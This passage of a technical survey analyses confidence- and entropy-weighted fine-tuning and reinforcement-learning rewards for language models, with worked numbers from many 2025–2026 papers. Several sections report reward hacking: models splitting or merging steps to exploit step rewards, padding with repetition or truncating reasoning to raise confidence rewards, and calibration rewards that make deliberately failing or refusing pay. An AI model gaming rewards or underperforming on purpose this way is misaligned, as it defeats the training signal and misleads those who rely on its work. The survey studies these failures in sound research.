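Models have learned to exploit rewards based on written steps, whose boundaries don't depend on uncertainty. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a baseline that penalised responses with more steps led the model to write a single, very long step. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models split simple operations into many steps when the reward included the average score per step, and put whole solutions into one step when the method divided the reward by the number of steps. A model can learn to write or omit a step marker directly, but to move an entropy cut it has to change its probabilities at particular positions. These cases therefore show that models can have strong incentives to move step boundaries, but not that entropy cuts create such incentives.

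## Supervised losses weighted by the model's own confidence

Many recent supervised losses weight each example by the model's confidence in it, which can change what the model learns as well as how fast it learns. This problem first appeared before language models, in networks that predict a number together with the expected error of that prediction.

### Networks that predict their own error

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, trained networks on tasks such as estimating the depth of every pixel in an image. For each pixel, the network outputs a prediction ŷ and a variance σ², which is the squared error it expects. If the true value is y, the loss is

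(y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

Suppose the prediction is off by 2. The table shows how the loss, and the gradient that corrects the prediction, depend on the predicted variance.

| Variance σ² | Error term | Log term | Loss | Size of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 2.32 | 0.02 |

Raising the variance from 1 to 4 lowers the loss and also shrinks the correction, so the network can lower its loss on a hard example by predicting a higher variance. Without the log term, the loss would fall towards zero as the variance grew, but the term makes the loss lowest when the variance equals the squared error, here 4. Kendall and Gal want the smaller correction, which they call learned attenuation, because it reduces the influence of wrong labels. They report gains of 1 to 3% from it.

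But a large error can also mean that the network hasn't learned the example yet. When the variance matches the squared error, the correction is one divided by the error, which is 0.5 for an error of 2 and 10 for an error of 0.1. An ordinary squared-error loss would give corrections of 2 and 0.1. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this problem in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* by fitting a sine wave with very little noise. With squared error, the network reached the best fit in about 100,000 updates. With the variance loss, part of the curve was still wrong after 10 million, and points there counted about a hundredth as much as under equal weighting. On a dataset of sliding objects, the network neglected the physical interactions that mattered most.

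Both losses have the same best prediction, so the log term makes the optimum correct, but it doesn't ensure that training reaches it. Seitzer and colleagues multiply the loss by σ^(2β), with a stop-gradient on that factor. Setting β = 0 leaves the original loss, and β = 1 restores the squared-error correction. They generally prefer β = 0.5, which gives both errors in the example a correction of 1.

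The stop-gradient is essential. Without it, the loss at β = 1 would be ½σ² log σ² + ½(y − ŷ)², which is lowest at σ² = 1/e (about 0.37) whatever the error is, so the network would learn to report the same variance for every input.

### Detached and differentiable token weights

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduce Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies this loss by p and uses a stop-gradient to treat that weight as a constant in each update. Since p × ∇log p equals ∇p, DFT has the same gradient as the loss 1 − p. It therefore maximises the average probability of the target tokens instead of their average log probability.

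If the weight stays differentiable, the loss is −p log p, which is zero at both p = 0 and p = 1 and peaks at p = 1/e. When p is below 1/e, the model can reduce its loss by making the correct token less likely. The table shows how each loss changes the correct token's logit at two probabilities.

| Loss | Change at p = 0.1 | Change at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| −log p (ordinary fine-tuning) | +0.90 | +0.20 |
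| −p log p, weight detached (DFT) | +0.09 | +0.16 |
| −p log p, weight differentiable | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| −(1 − p) log p (focal loss) | +1.02 | +0.08 |

The first three rows follow from the formulas 1 − p, p(1 − p) and p(1 − p)(1 + log p). At p = 0.1, log p is −2.30, which makes the last of these negative. Focal loss is an older method that gives hard examples extra weight, and Wu and colleagues present DFT as its inverse. In that comparison they write their loss simply as −p log p, but their definition includes the stop-gradient, and a programmer who left it out would train the model to unlearn the targets it found least likely. (Differentiable weights in reinforcement learning, by contrast, could reverse the update at confident tokens.)

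### Where each weight leads

A weight can also change the probabilities the model converges to. Suppose that, after a certain kind of prefix, the training texts continue with token A 60% of the time and token B 40%. The table shows the model's long-run probabilities if nothing else affects its predictions after this prefix.

| Weight on each target token | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 60% | 40% |
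| Token entropy at the prefix, detached | 60% | 40% |
| Model's current probability (DFT) | 100% | 0% |
| Original model's probability, 30% for A and 70% for B | 39% | 61% |

An entropy weight is the same for A and B, so it changes only the speed of learning. DFT weights them differently, so even when the model already matches the data at 60/40, DFT raises A's logit by 0.048 and lowers B's by the same amount, and it continues until B has disappeared. This self-referential incentive towards certainty exists for the same reason as the one from surprisal weights in reinforcement learning, where two tokens after the same prefix can also receive different weights.

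*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result. The proof assumes that training fully solves the weighted problem before it recomputes the weights. Each round then multiplies the model's probabilities by the data's and rescales them to add up to 1. If the model starts at 50/50, A has 60% after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten. Real training takes small gradient steps instead, but in the two-token case these lead to the same result.

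Most long prefixes occur only once in a training set, with a single target. Ordinary fine-tuning and DFT then both push that target's probability towards 1, and DFT's weight changes only the size of each target's gradient. But a network generalises between similar prefixes, so their different continuations still compete for probability, and DFT favours those the model already rates as more likely.

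### What Dynamic Fine-Tuning gains

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions. The table gives average accuracy on five tests for four of the models.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

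These gains are much larger than most of those from token weights in reinforcement learning, but the theory behind DFT doesn't explain them well. Wu and colleagues rewrite fine-tuning as a policy gradient in which the reward is 1 for reproducing the reference text and 0 otherwise, divided by the text's probability. They argue that this division makes updates on unlikely text too large, so they multiply by the probability to cancel it. This argument concerns the probability of the whole response, but the method worked only when applied to individual tokens. When they weighted whole responses, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 15.8, no better than before training, because the weights were too small for it to learn anything.

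The sharpening effect is a better explanation. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) repeated the DFT experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and also measured the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts. DFT raised average accuracy from 21.0% to 35.9% but lowered that share from 64.1% to 53.9%. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time, but it lost some of the variety in its attempts that had occasionally let it solve others.

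The entropy weight in the previous table also has a published counterpart, EAFT, which gives uncertain positions more weight. In the same experiments, EAFT scored 23.1% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 23.6% on Qwen3-8B-Base, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 23.5% and 23.2%. Differences this small are roughly what we would expect from a weight that changes only the speed of learning.

### Taking the weights from a frozen model

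Wang, Salzmann and colleagues propose PriFT-prob, which keeps DFT's formula but computes p with a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. Training no longer changes the loss weights, so both the loop and the incentive to sharpen disappear. The table compares PriFT-prob with the alternatives. Each cell gives average accuracy, then the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

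| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.0 / 64.1 | 23.5 / 55.5 | 35.9 / 53.9 | 39.7 / 68.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 29.9 / 66.4 | 23.2 / 55.0 | 36.4 / 57.4 | 36.7 / 63.8 |

On the second model, freezing the weights hardly changed average accuracy but recovered 6 points of the second measure, which still ended below its starting value. Freezing the weights also led to better results after later reinforcement learning. After the same DAPO training, the Qwen3 model averaged 42.7% when it started from ordinary fine-tuning, 39.6% from DFT and 46.2% from frozen weights. DFT makes the model nearly certain, which presumably leaves fewer alternatives for reinforcement learning to select.

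Wang, Salzmann and colleagues observed the loop by sorting the tokens of 64 held-out medical answers into five groups by their original probability and tracking each group's probability during DFT. The favoured groups rose almost to certainty, and the lowest fell towards zero. Ordinary fine-tuning caused the same drift, but more weakly.

Breaking the loop is only part of the explanation. It also matters that the weights reflect the original model's confidence. Another test used a reference model that had been trained with DFT on 2,000 examples before being frozen. The new model did substantially worse, even though the weights were just as fixed as before. When the reference was trained further, the new model did worse than with live weights.

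If the loss weights are frozen, that judgement becomes a permanent bias. The model settles on the data's probabilities multiplied by the original model's, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the training texts give the right continuation 95% of the time and a common misconception 5% of the time, but the original model gave them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.60 respectively. The products are 0.0095 and 0.03, so the fully trained model would still choose the misconception 76% of the time.

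Hu and colleagues try to improve the frozen copy's judgement by showing it the correct final answer, which the model in training doesn't see. By Bayes' rule, the weight on a token is then its original probability times the factor by which it raises the chance of that answer. If a token has a probability of 0.2 and raises the chance of the right answer from 0.25 to 0.5, its weight is 0.4. This holds only if the copy uses the answer as Bayes' rule requires, and a language model given a hint in its prompt might not. In the experiment from *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, hints mainly changed the probabilities of words with easy substitutes.

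On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method averaged 42.7% on five mathematics tests, compared with 38.7% for the frozen weights of Wang, Salzmann and colleagues. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it scored 47.8%, below their 48.6%, though a variant that trains only on a response's better-supported tokens reached 49.7%. Hu and colleagues also let the copy that sees the answer change along with the model, again with a stop-gradient. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this lowered average accuracy from 32.9% to 29.8%. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts hardly changed on average, but it rose 11 percentage points on one of the five tests.

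### Old knowledge and new facts

Confidence weighting assumes that training a model to produce text it finds very unlikely damages what it already knows. The evidence supports this more for frozen weights than for live ones, which DFT uses. When Wang, Salzmann and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on programming exercises, its HumanEval+ score fell from 82.9% to 68.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, to 60.4% with DFT and only to 76.8% with frozen weights. They and Hu and colleagues both found that DFT also moves the next-token probabilities further from the original model's than ordinary fine-tuning does. DFT's updates start in directions the model already favours, but the feedback loop then moves the model much further in those directions.

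The same preference hurts when the model has to learn something new. If the correct token starts at a probability of 0.001, ordinary fine-tuning raises its logit by 0.999 and DFT by 0.001. Wu and colleagues found this limit themselves on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into a search engine. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6%, and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. In the medical experiments with frozen weights, training only on the less likely half of the tokens also worked better, giving 35.7% accuracy compared with 30.6% for the more likely half.

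In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) designed tests around facts the model couldn't already know. In one test, they replaced the doses on drug labels with invented ones and trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the altered text. The table shows the typical probability per token of the invented dose, calculated from their average log probabilities.

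| Training | Typical probability of the taught dose |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34% |
| DFT | 0.001% |
| DFT with a penalty for leaving the original model | 0.8% |
| Frozen mask (PriFT-mass) | 0.3% |

All three confidence rules left the taught dose less likely than before training. PriFT-mass, the second method of Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, trains only on tokens that the original model ranked above at least half of its probability mass, so it gives no weight to most facts to which that model gave a low probability.

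DFT didn't protect the old facts either. In a companion test with altered housing statutes, the typical probability of the true value fell from 7% to 1.8% under ordinary fine-tuning, which at least replaced it with the taught value, and to 0.04% under DFT.

Frozen probabilities did better than the mask. Heimann and Jacob also taught models the answers to real legal questions and measured how often the model ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is chance. On Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the score was 0.56 before training, 0.65 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.64 with frozen probabilities and 0.53 with DFT. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.67 with frozen probabilities and 0.63 with ordinary fine-tuning. Frozen probabilities and DFT may differ so much because of their gradients. If other updates make a target less likely, its gradient under DFT shrinks along with p, but under a frozen weight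 it stays about the same small size.

Their own remedy weights tokens by role instead of by confidence. In the legal data, citations accounted for 81% of the loss and the answers for 5%. Giving the answers a larger share raised the Qwen score to 0.77. This requires a person or another model to mark which tokens state the fact.

### Two reasons for a low probability

A target token can have a low probability because the model spreads probability over many tokens or because it puts most of the probability on a different one. Several methods from 2026 tell these cases apart by using both the target's probability and the spread of the whole distribution. Some give more weight to the first case, and others to the second.

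Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, compare the target's rank R among the model's predictions with E, the average rank of a token sampled from the model. Their method, RankTuner, uses the weight

2^(f(E) − f(R)), where f(x) = 1 / log₂(x + 1)

For the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), E is 1.7, and a target in third place gets a weight of 1.15. For (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), E is 1.04, and a third-place target gets 1.39. DFT would give these targets weights of 0.2 and 0.01. RankTuner thus gives the most weight to confident mistakes, which the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) identifies as its purpose. The incentive this creates is the opposite of DFT's. RankTuner gives more weight to whichever token the model ranks lower, so with the 60/40 data the model would settle at about 54/46, slightly less certain than the texts.

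RankTuner is meant to ignore filler and interchangeable words, where a low probability means little. To test this, Yu, Wei and colleagues inserted noise into training texts and measured how much of it landed among the 10% of tokens with the highest weights. The share was 55% with an entropy rule, 40% with a probability rule and 26% with RankTuner. Random selection would have caught 10%, so RankTuner still gives noise too much weight, though much less than the other two rules.

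Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, take the other side (they are not the group behind EMPG). They regard a target that contradicts a confident model as probable noise. Their loss is (1 − p^α)/α, which changes the target's logit by

p^α × (1 − p)

The loss is close to ordinary fine-tuning when α is near 0 and is the same as DFT when α = 1. DEFT sets α according to how concentrated the model's whole distribution is. A target with p = 0.01 keeps 63% of its ordinary weight if the distribution is flat enough for α to be 0.1, but only 1% if the model is so sure of another token that α is 1.

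The DEFT paper also derives a formula that sets α from p alone, rising from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. If α is treated as a constant in each update, this version stays close to ordinary fine-tuning, because α is small wherever p is small and p^α therefore never falls below 0.88. DEFT's distinguishing feature is therefore its use of the rest of the distribution. In tests on seven base models, the paper reports better results than ordinary fine-tuning in nearly all domains, with the largest gains where the model started out either strong or weak.

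Either side can be right, depending on the data. When a model confidently predicts a different token from the one in a textbook solution, its token may begin an equally good phrasing, but when the text is a new statute, the model is out of date. The probabilities look the same in both cases, so no function of them can determine which token to trust.

Li, He and colleagues (2026) object in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that a detached weight that is never negative can strengthen or weaken the push towards a target, but can't undo something harmful the model has already learned. Their method, SCALE, therefore starts with ordinary fine-tuning, freezes the result, and then trains small gates that set how strongly to apply each part of the learned change at each token. A gate of 1 keeps the change as it is, 0 removes it, a negative value reverses it and a value above 1 amplifies it.

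In this stage, the gates learn only to make the model more certain, by minimising token entropy. This helps only if the model already favours the correct token. With two options, lowering the entropy raises the correct token's probability if it starts at 0.7 but lowers it if it starts at 0.3. Li and colleagues state this condition, which also matters for training that rewards confidence without labels. On three Qwen models, SCALE averaged 37.8, 43.6 and 36.6% on mathematics tests, 5.0, 6.1 and 1.9 points above DFT. All three models started with some mathematical ability, and the experiments did not test new facts.

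### Distillation weighted by the student's uncertainty

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a stronger teacher. In the on-policy form, the student writes a response and the teacher scores every token in it, so the weights can come from either model. *CAST* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes its weights from the student's token entropy, without backpropagating through them, so the policy is again weighting its own updates.

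CAST divides a response into chunks, which are six tokens long when the teacher and student models use different tokenizers. A chunk's advantage is the teacher's log probability minus the student's, summed over the chunk's tokens. CAST divides this whole advantage among the tokens in proportion to the student's entropy times a smoothness factor, which is smaller where the teacher's scores change abruptly.

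Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Mistral-7B as the student. They trained each variant with three seeds and kept the checkpoint with the best average score on six tests.

| Credit within a chunk | Average of six tests | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 44.8 ± 0.2 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| By student entropy | 45.2 ± 0.6 | 49.0 | 17.8 |
| By entropy and smoothness (CAST) | 47.0 ± 0.3 | 45.6 | 27.9 |

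Using entropy alone raised the mathematics score but lowered the programming score, leaving almost no overall gain. The advantage appeared only when entropy was combined with the teacher's signal. It also matters which tokens receive which weights, since shuffling the weights within each chunk lowered the average to 44.2 in a single run, below the average with equal credit.

The reward subtracts the student's log probability, which is the same as adding its surprisal, so this term pushes the student towards higher entropy. The teacher's part of the reward balances this push, and the two cancel when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Equal credit has the same property.

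Sharing a chunk's advantage among its tokens by entropy adds a smaller side effect, because a token's share depends on the tokens after it. Ignoring the smoothness factor, suppose the first token of a two-token chunk is sampled where the entropy is 1 nat. It receives 80% of the chunk's advantage if the entropy at the second step is 0.25 nats, and 50% if it is 1 nat. When the advantage is negative, a token that leads to confident text therefore receives more of it. Text that the student samples is on average more probable under the student than under the teacher, so with a shared tokenizer chunk advantages average below zero, and the side effect should favour uncertainty, but only within the chunk. Yang and colleagues recorded higher entropy late in training with CAST than with an earlier distillation method, but that method also lacked CAST's penalty for drifting from the initial model and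 sampled fewer responses per prompt.

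## Training runs that reward uncertainty or confidence itself

Token weights and segment cuts mostly act on a signal from another source, such as an answer check or a target text. Some training runs instead include the policy's uncertainty in the reward, which makes the incentive explicit and shows how a policy responds to it.

### Entropy as a reward

*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) studies soft actor-critic, a robot-control method that adds an entropy reward to the task reward. In its simplest task, the agent starts at the left end of a chain of five positions and loses 0.05 reward per step until it reaches the right end, which ends the episode. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and it moves right only if the number is at least 0.8. A policy that picks the number uniformly has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. With an entropy weight of 0.2,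 it gets a bonus of about 0.14 per step, for a net gain of about 0.09. These gains stop when the agent reaches the goal. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step, wandering forever is worth about 8.9.

With a fixed entropy weight, the agent hardly made any progress. When the algorithm could lower the weight during training, the agent eventually learned the task, but more slowly. In a version where the episode continued after the agent reached the right end, the agent learned to go there and stay, since it could collect the bonus anywhere. The agent had therefore failed because reaching the goal stopped the bonus. A simulated two-legged robot exploited a similar loophole by doing the splits and staying on the ground until time ran out.

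Yu, Zhang and Xu distinguish an entropy reward from an entropy cost. The cost makes the policy more random in its current situation. The reward also credits an action for leading to later situations where the policy acts randomly. Dropping the reward and keeping the cost solved the chain task, as did subtracting the reward's running average from it. EMPG's bonus for a confident next step works like an entropy reward, except that it favors low entropy and covers only the next step.

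For language models, the usual entropy bonus is a term in the loss, which avoids the problem with endings but creates another. *TRE* (2026) points out that the bonus flattens the distribution over a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, most of which make no sense at any given position. If the policy is certain of one token, moving 1% of the probability to a single alternative adds 0.056 nats of entropy, but spreading it over 150,000 tokens adds 0.175. If 0.1% of sampled tokens are nonsense, a 1,000-token response has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

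The useful range of bonus sizes is therefore narrow. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a coefficient of 0.005 made the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B explode by step 40, while 0.001 did not. *TRE* found that a coefficient of 0.0001 helped on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown with a response limit of 32 tokens, but not at 512. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) argues that the misdirected pressure grows with response length and vocabulary size, and shows a bonus driving a policy to a uniform distribution. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proposes computing entropy over a smaller set of tokens and adjusting the coefficient during training.

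### Confidence in place of an answer check

Confidence rewards instead encourage the model to be more certain. Researchers use them mainly when they have no correct answers to check against. The table defines four of these rewards, and its last two columns give the reward for a one-token response if the policy samples the most likely token from each distribution.

| Reward | Definition | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) |
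|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | average divergence of the next-token distribution from a uniform one | 0.07 | 1.75 |
| Token-level entropy | minus the average token entropy | −1.03 | −0.15 |
| Trajectory-level entropy | average log probability of the sampled tokens | −0.69 | −0.03 |
| Probability | product of the sampled tokens' probabilities | 0.50 | 0.97 |

The formula for self-certainty at one position, with a vocabulary of N tokens, is

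−log N − (1/N) × Σ log p

This sum weights every token in the vocabulary equally, however unlikely. If the second distribution changes to (0.97, 0.0299, 0.0001), self-certainty rises from 1.75 to 3.15, while entropy falls only from 0.154 to 0.135. A policy can therefore raise its self-certainty a lot by making very unlikely tokens even less likely, which hardly changes what it writes.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which replaces the answer check in GRPO with self-certainty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% that GRPO reached when trained with correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 8.5%.

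The reward still has a strong effect when the responses hardly differ in confidence, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If eight responses have evenly spaced scores, the most confident one gets an advantage of +1.53 whether the scores span 5 nats or 0.005.

### Why the gains don't last

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each of the four rewards in the table and with majority voting, which rewards a response if its final answer is the most common one in its group. Each method was tuned separately. Accuracy rose at first, then fell in nearly all settings. The most stable configuration tested collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

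The probability reward produced very short answers because it multiplies token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 50-token response earns 0.61 and a 500-token response earns 0.007, so a short guess earns more than a long, careful solution. The two entropy rewards led to repetition because they average over tokens. If a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5 nats, adding 300 tokens of repeated text with almost no entropy lowers the average to about 0.125, which raises the reward without improving the solution. Self-certainty and majority voting degraded more gradually.

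The paper also proves that if the most common answer never changes, majority voting makes the policy converge to giving only that answer. Suppose an answer starts with 40% of the probability, the penalty for moving away from the old policy has a coefficient of 1, and each round fully solves the optimisation. The answer's share then rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds, whether or not it is correct.

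The same sharpening occurred when the researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH500, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. The model's most likely answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three problems. On the other 22, the model mostly became more certain of its initial answer.

However, early gains don't require correct training answers. In another run, the researchers trained the model on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong, and accuracy on two other mathematics tests still improved. Sharpening can reinforce errors on the training problems and still help on a new problem if the model already leans towards the right answer.

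Small training sets also prevented collapse. With majority voting, runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. The paper suggests that a small set changes the policy only locally. With majority voting, every advantage is zero once all responses to a prompt agree, so that prompt stops driving updates. Self-certainty scores almost always differ slightly, so they continue to produce nonzero advantages.

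### The same rewards on programming problems

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence rewards on 6,753 programming problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The rewards were self-certainty, the two entropy rewards, and the probability gap between the two most likely tokens. The control was GRPO with real test cases. The table compares the policies early in training with those at step 100.

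| Measure | Early in training | Confidence rewards | GRPO with test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

Accuracy on LiveCodeBench again rose early in training. With the token-entropy reward, it peaked at 16.6% at step 30, above the 15.4% that GRPO reached at step 100. With the self-certainty reward, it fell to 9.3% by step 200. Some of the early gain may come from responses becoming short enough to finish, because they initially averaged 7,300 tokens, close to the limit of 8,192. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, GRPO led 17.9% to 14.7% at step 80.

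The shortening is surprising because all four rewards average over tokens, which *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* had suggested would probably reduce the bias towards brevity. But a policy can raise its average confidence by leaving out uncertain reasoning or by padding with repeated text, and the policies in the code study did both.

Rewarding confidence also weakened the link between confidence and correctness that had made the reward useful. Jin, Zhao and colleagues found that training raised confidence for correct and incorrect programs alike, so the two groups' confidence levels overlapped more.

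They then tried to repair the policies with 40 steps of GRPO. Starting from step 50 of the self-certainty run, GRPO reached 15.1%, about the same as training from scratch, but starting from step 105 it reached only 12.0%. The corresponding scores for token entropy were 15.1% and 14.8%, so a collapse in entropy doesn't always prevent recovery.

### Attempts to correct confidence rewards

The most extreme divergence between confidence and accuracy is in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). When Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were trained with Intuitor, self-certainty kept rising while validation accuracy on mathematics fell to zero. Self-certainty had been among the most stable rewards in the earlier study of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so its stability relative to other rewards depends on the set-up.

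The proposed remedy, SIF, sorts the tokens of each response by self-certainty and compares responses at several levels, from the most certain tokens to the least. Responses below a minimum length aren't eligible. A response earns a reward of 1 only if it wins enough of these comparisons against at least three quarters of the other eligible responses. The table shows average accuracy on 12 tests. The SIF column uses the final checkpoint, while Intuitor and GRPO use the checkpoint with the best validation score.

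| Model | Before training | Intuitor | SIF | GRPO with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

SIF does well, but it still rewards confidence, and on two of the models its final scores were 0.7 and 1.3 points below those of its best checkpoints. The other methods' scores come from checkpoints chosen using correct answers, so stopping before the collapse isn't entirely label-free.

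In open-ended writing, the problem with rewarding confidence is that it makes the text bland. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers a policy whose reward for each token is the log probability a fine-tuned model assigns to it. The expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so the policy that maximizes it always picks the token the fine-tuned model rates most likely. If that model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, sampling from its distribution yields an average reward of −1.03, while always choosing the first token yields −0.69.

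The correction adds credit for tokens that the fine-tuned model finds more likely than the original model did, and the extra credit shrinks as a token becomes nearly certain. On a long-form writing test, fine-tuning alone scored 83.1, the plain confidence reward 84.5 and the corrected reward 86.3. Entropy also fell more slowly with the correction. The plain reward still improved the score, so pushing a model towards predictable text doesn't immediately make its writing worse.

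### Rewards for stated confidence

When the reward depends on a confidence that the model states in words, the model can match its confidence to its accuracy by changing either its confidence or its accuracy. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, first trained a model to answer correctly and then rewarded only its calibration, or how closely its stated confidence matched its success rate. The calibration reward rose while responses became much shorter. When asked to find an unknown in a simple vector problem, the model output a confidence of 0.003 and a statement that it needed more context.

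Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, explain when failing on purpose pays. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A model that tries its best and honestly reports its chance of success earns on average

c × f(c) + (1 − c) × g(c)

If this quantity ever falls as c rises, a model can gain by making itself less likely to succeed and reporting the lower chance honestly. The table gives its value for three rules based on the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between confidence and outcome.

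| Rule | c = 0 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | 0 | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Correctness + Brier score | 0 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier score | 0 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |

With the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores higher than any honest attempt that might fail. With the doubled score, failing on purpose scores higher than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 1/2. The middle rule never rewards deliberate failure. Tan, Lin and colleagues prove that a rule is safe if f′(c)/(c − 1) equals g′(c)/c and is never positive, and if a correct answer scores at least as high as a wrong one as confidence approaches zero.

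Their training runs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct are largely consistent with this. With the Brier score alone, accuracy was almost zero on all four datasets. On a reading test from which the researchers had removed some of the source passages, the doubled score hurt accuracy proportionally more on hard questions, where it fell from 21% with training for correctness alone to 10%, than on easy ones, where it fell from 63% to 53%. On BigMath, however, the doubled score made almost no difference, even on hard problems that the model solved only about a third of the time, so a policy doesn't necessarily exploit an incentive in the reward formula.

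The way Li, Wu and colleagues score confidence may also have contributed to the refusals they observed. They score stated confidence against the success rate of the whole group, so every response to a prompt has the same target. In a group of 16, one refusal lowers that target by at most 1/16, and it does so for all 16 responses. Differences in reward therefore come almost entirely from differences in stated confidence. This could create a feedback loop in which training favours low confidence on hard questions, the model tends to refuse after stating low confidence, and the refusals then make low confidence more accurate.

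Li, Wu and colleagues prevent the collapse by training for calibration and correctness together, applying the calibration reward to the confidence tokens and the correctness reward to the answer tokens. Compared with applying the combined reward to the whole response, this improved calibration on code and factual questions but lowered mathematics accuracy from 52.8% to 49.9%.

### Paying the model to say "uncertain"

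A simpler scheme gives a fixed reward for declining to answer, somewhere between 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct one. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, show that GRPO discourages such responses when

share correct > r / (1 − r) × share wrong

where r is the fixed reward. They describe this as a bias in GRPO. But the condition is the same as saying that the success rate among answered attempts exceeds r, so GRPO discourages abstention exactly when answering pays better. The incentive to abstain below that rate is just as direct. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on difficult mathematics with r at 0.5 or higher, the share of "uncertain" responses rose to 100%. At that point the model had no correct attempts left to learn from.

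UCPO compares correct and wrong answers only with each other and gives "uncertain" responses the advantage of a correct answer times a factor γ:

γ = W/(U + W) × (1 − U) − R/(R + W) × U

R, W and U are the shares of correct, wrong and uncertain responses to the prompt. The advantages of the answered attempts sum to zero, so training encourages abstention when γ is positive and discourages it when γ is negative. If half of the answered attempts are correct, γ changes sign when about 44% of responses are uncertain. If 80% are correct, it changes sign at about 29%. UCPO thus replaces a constant incentive with one that moves the share of abstentions towards a target.

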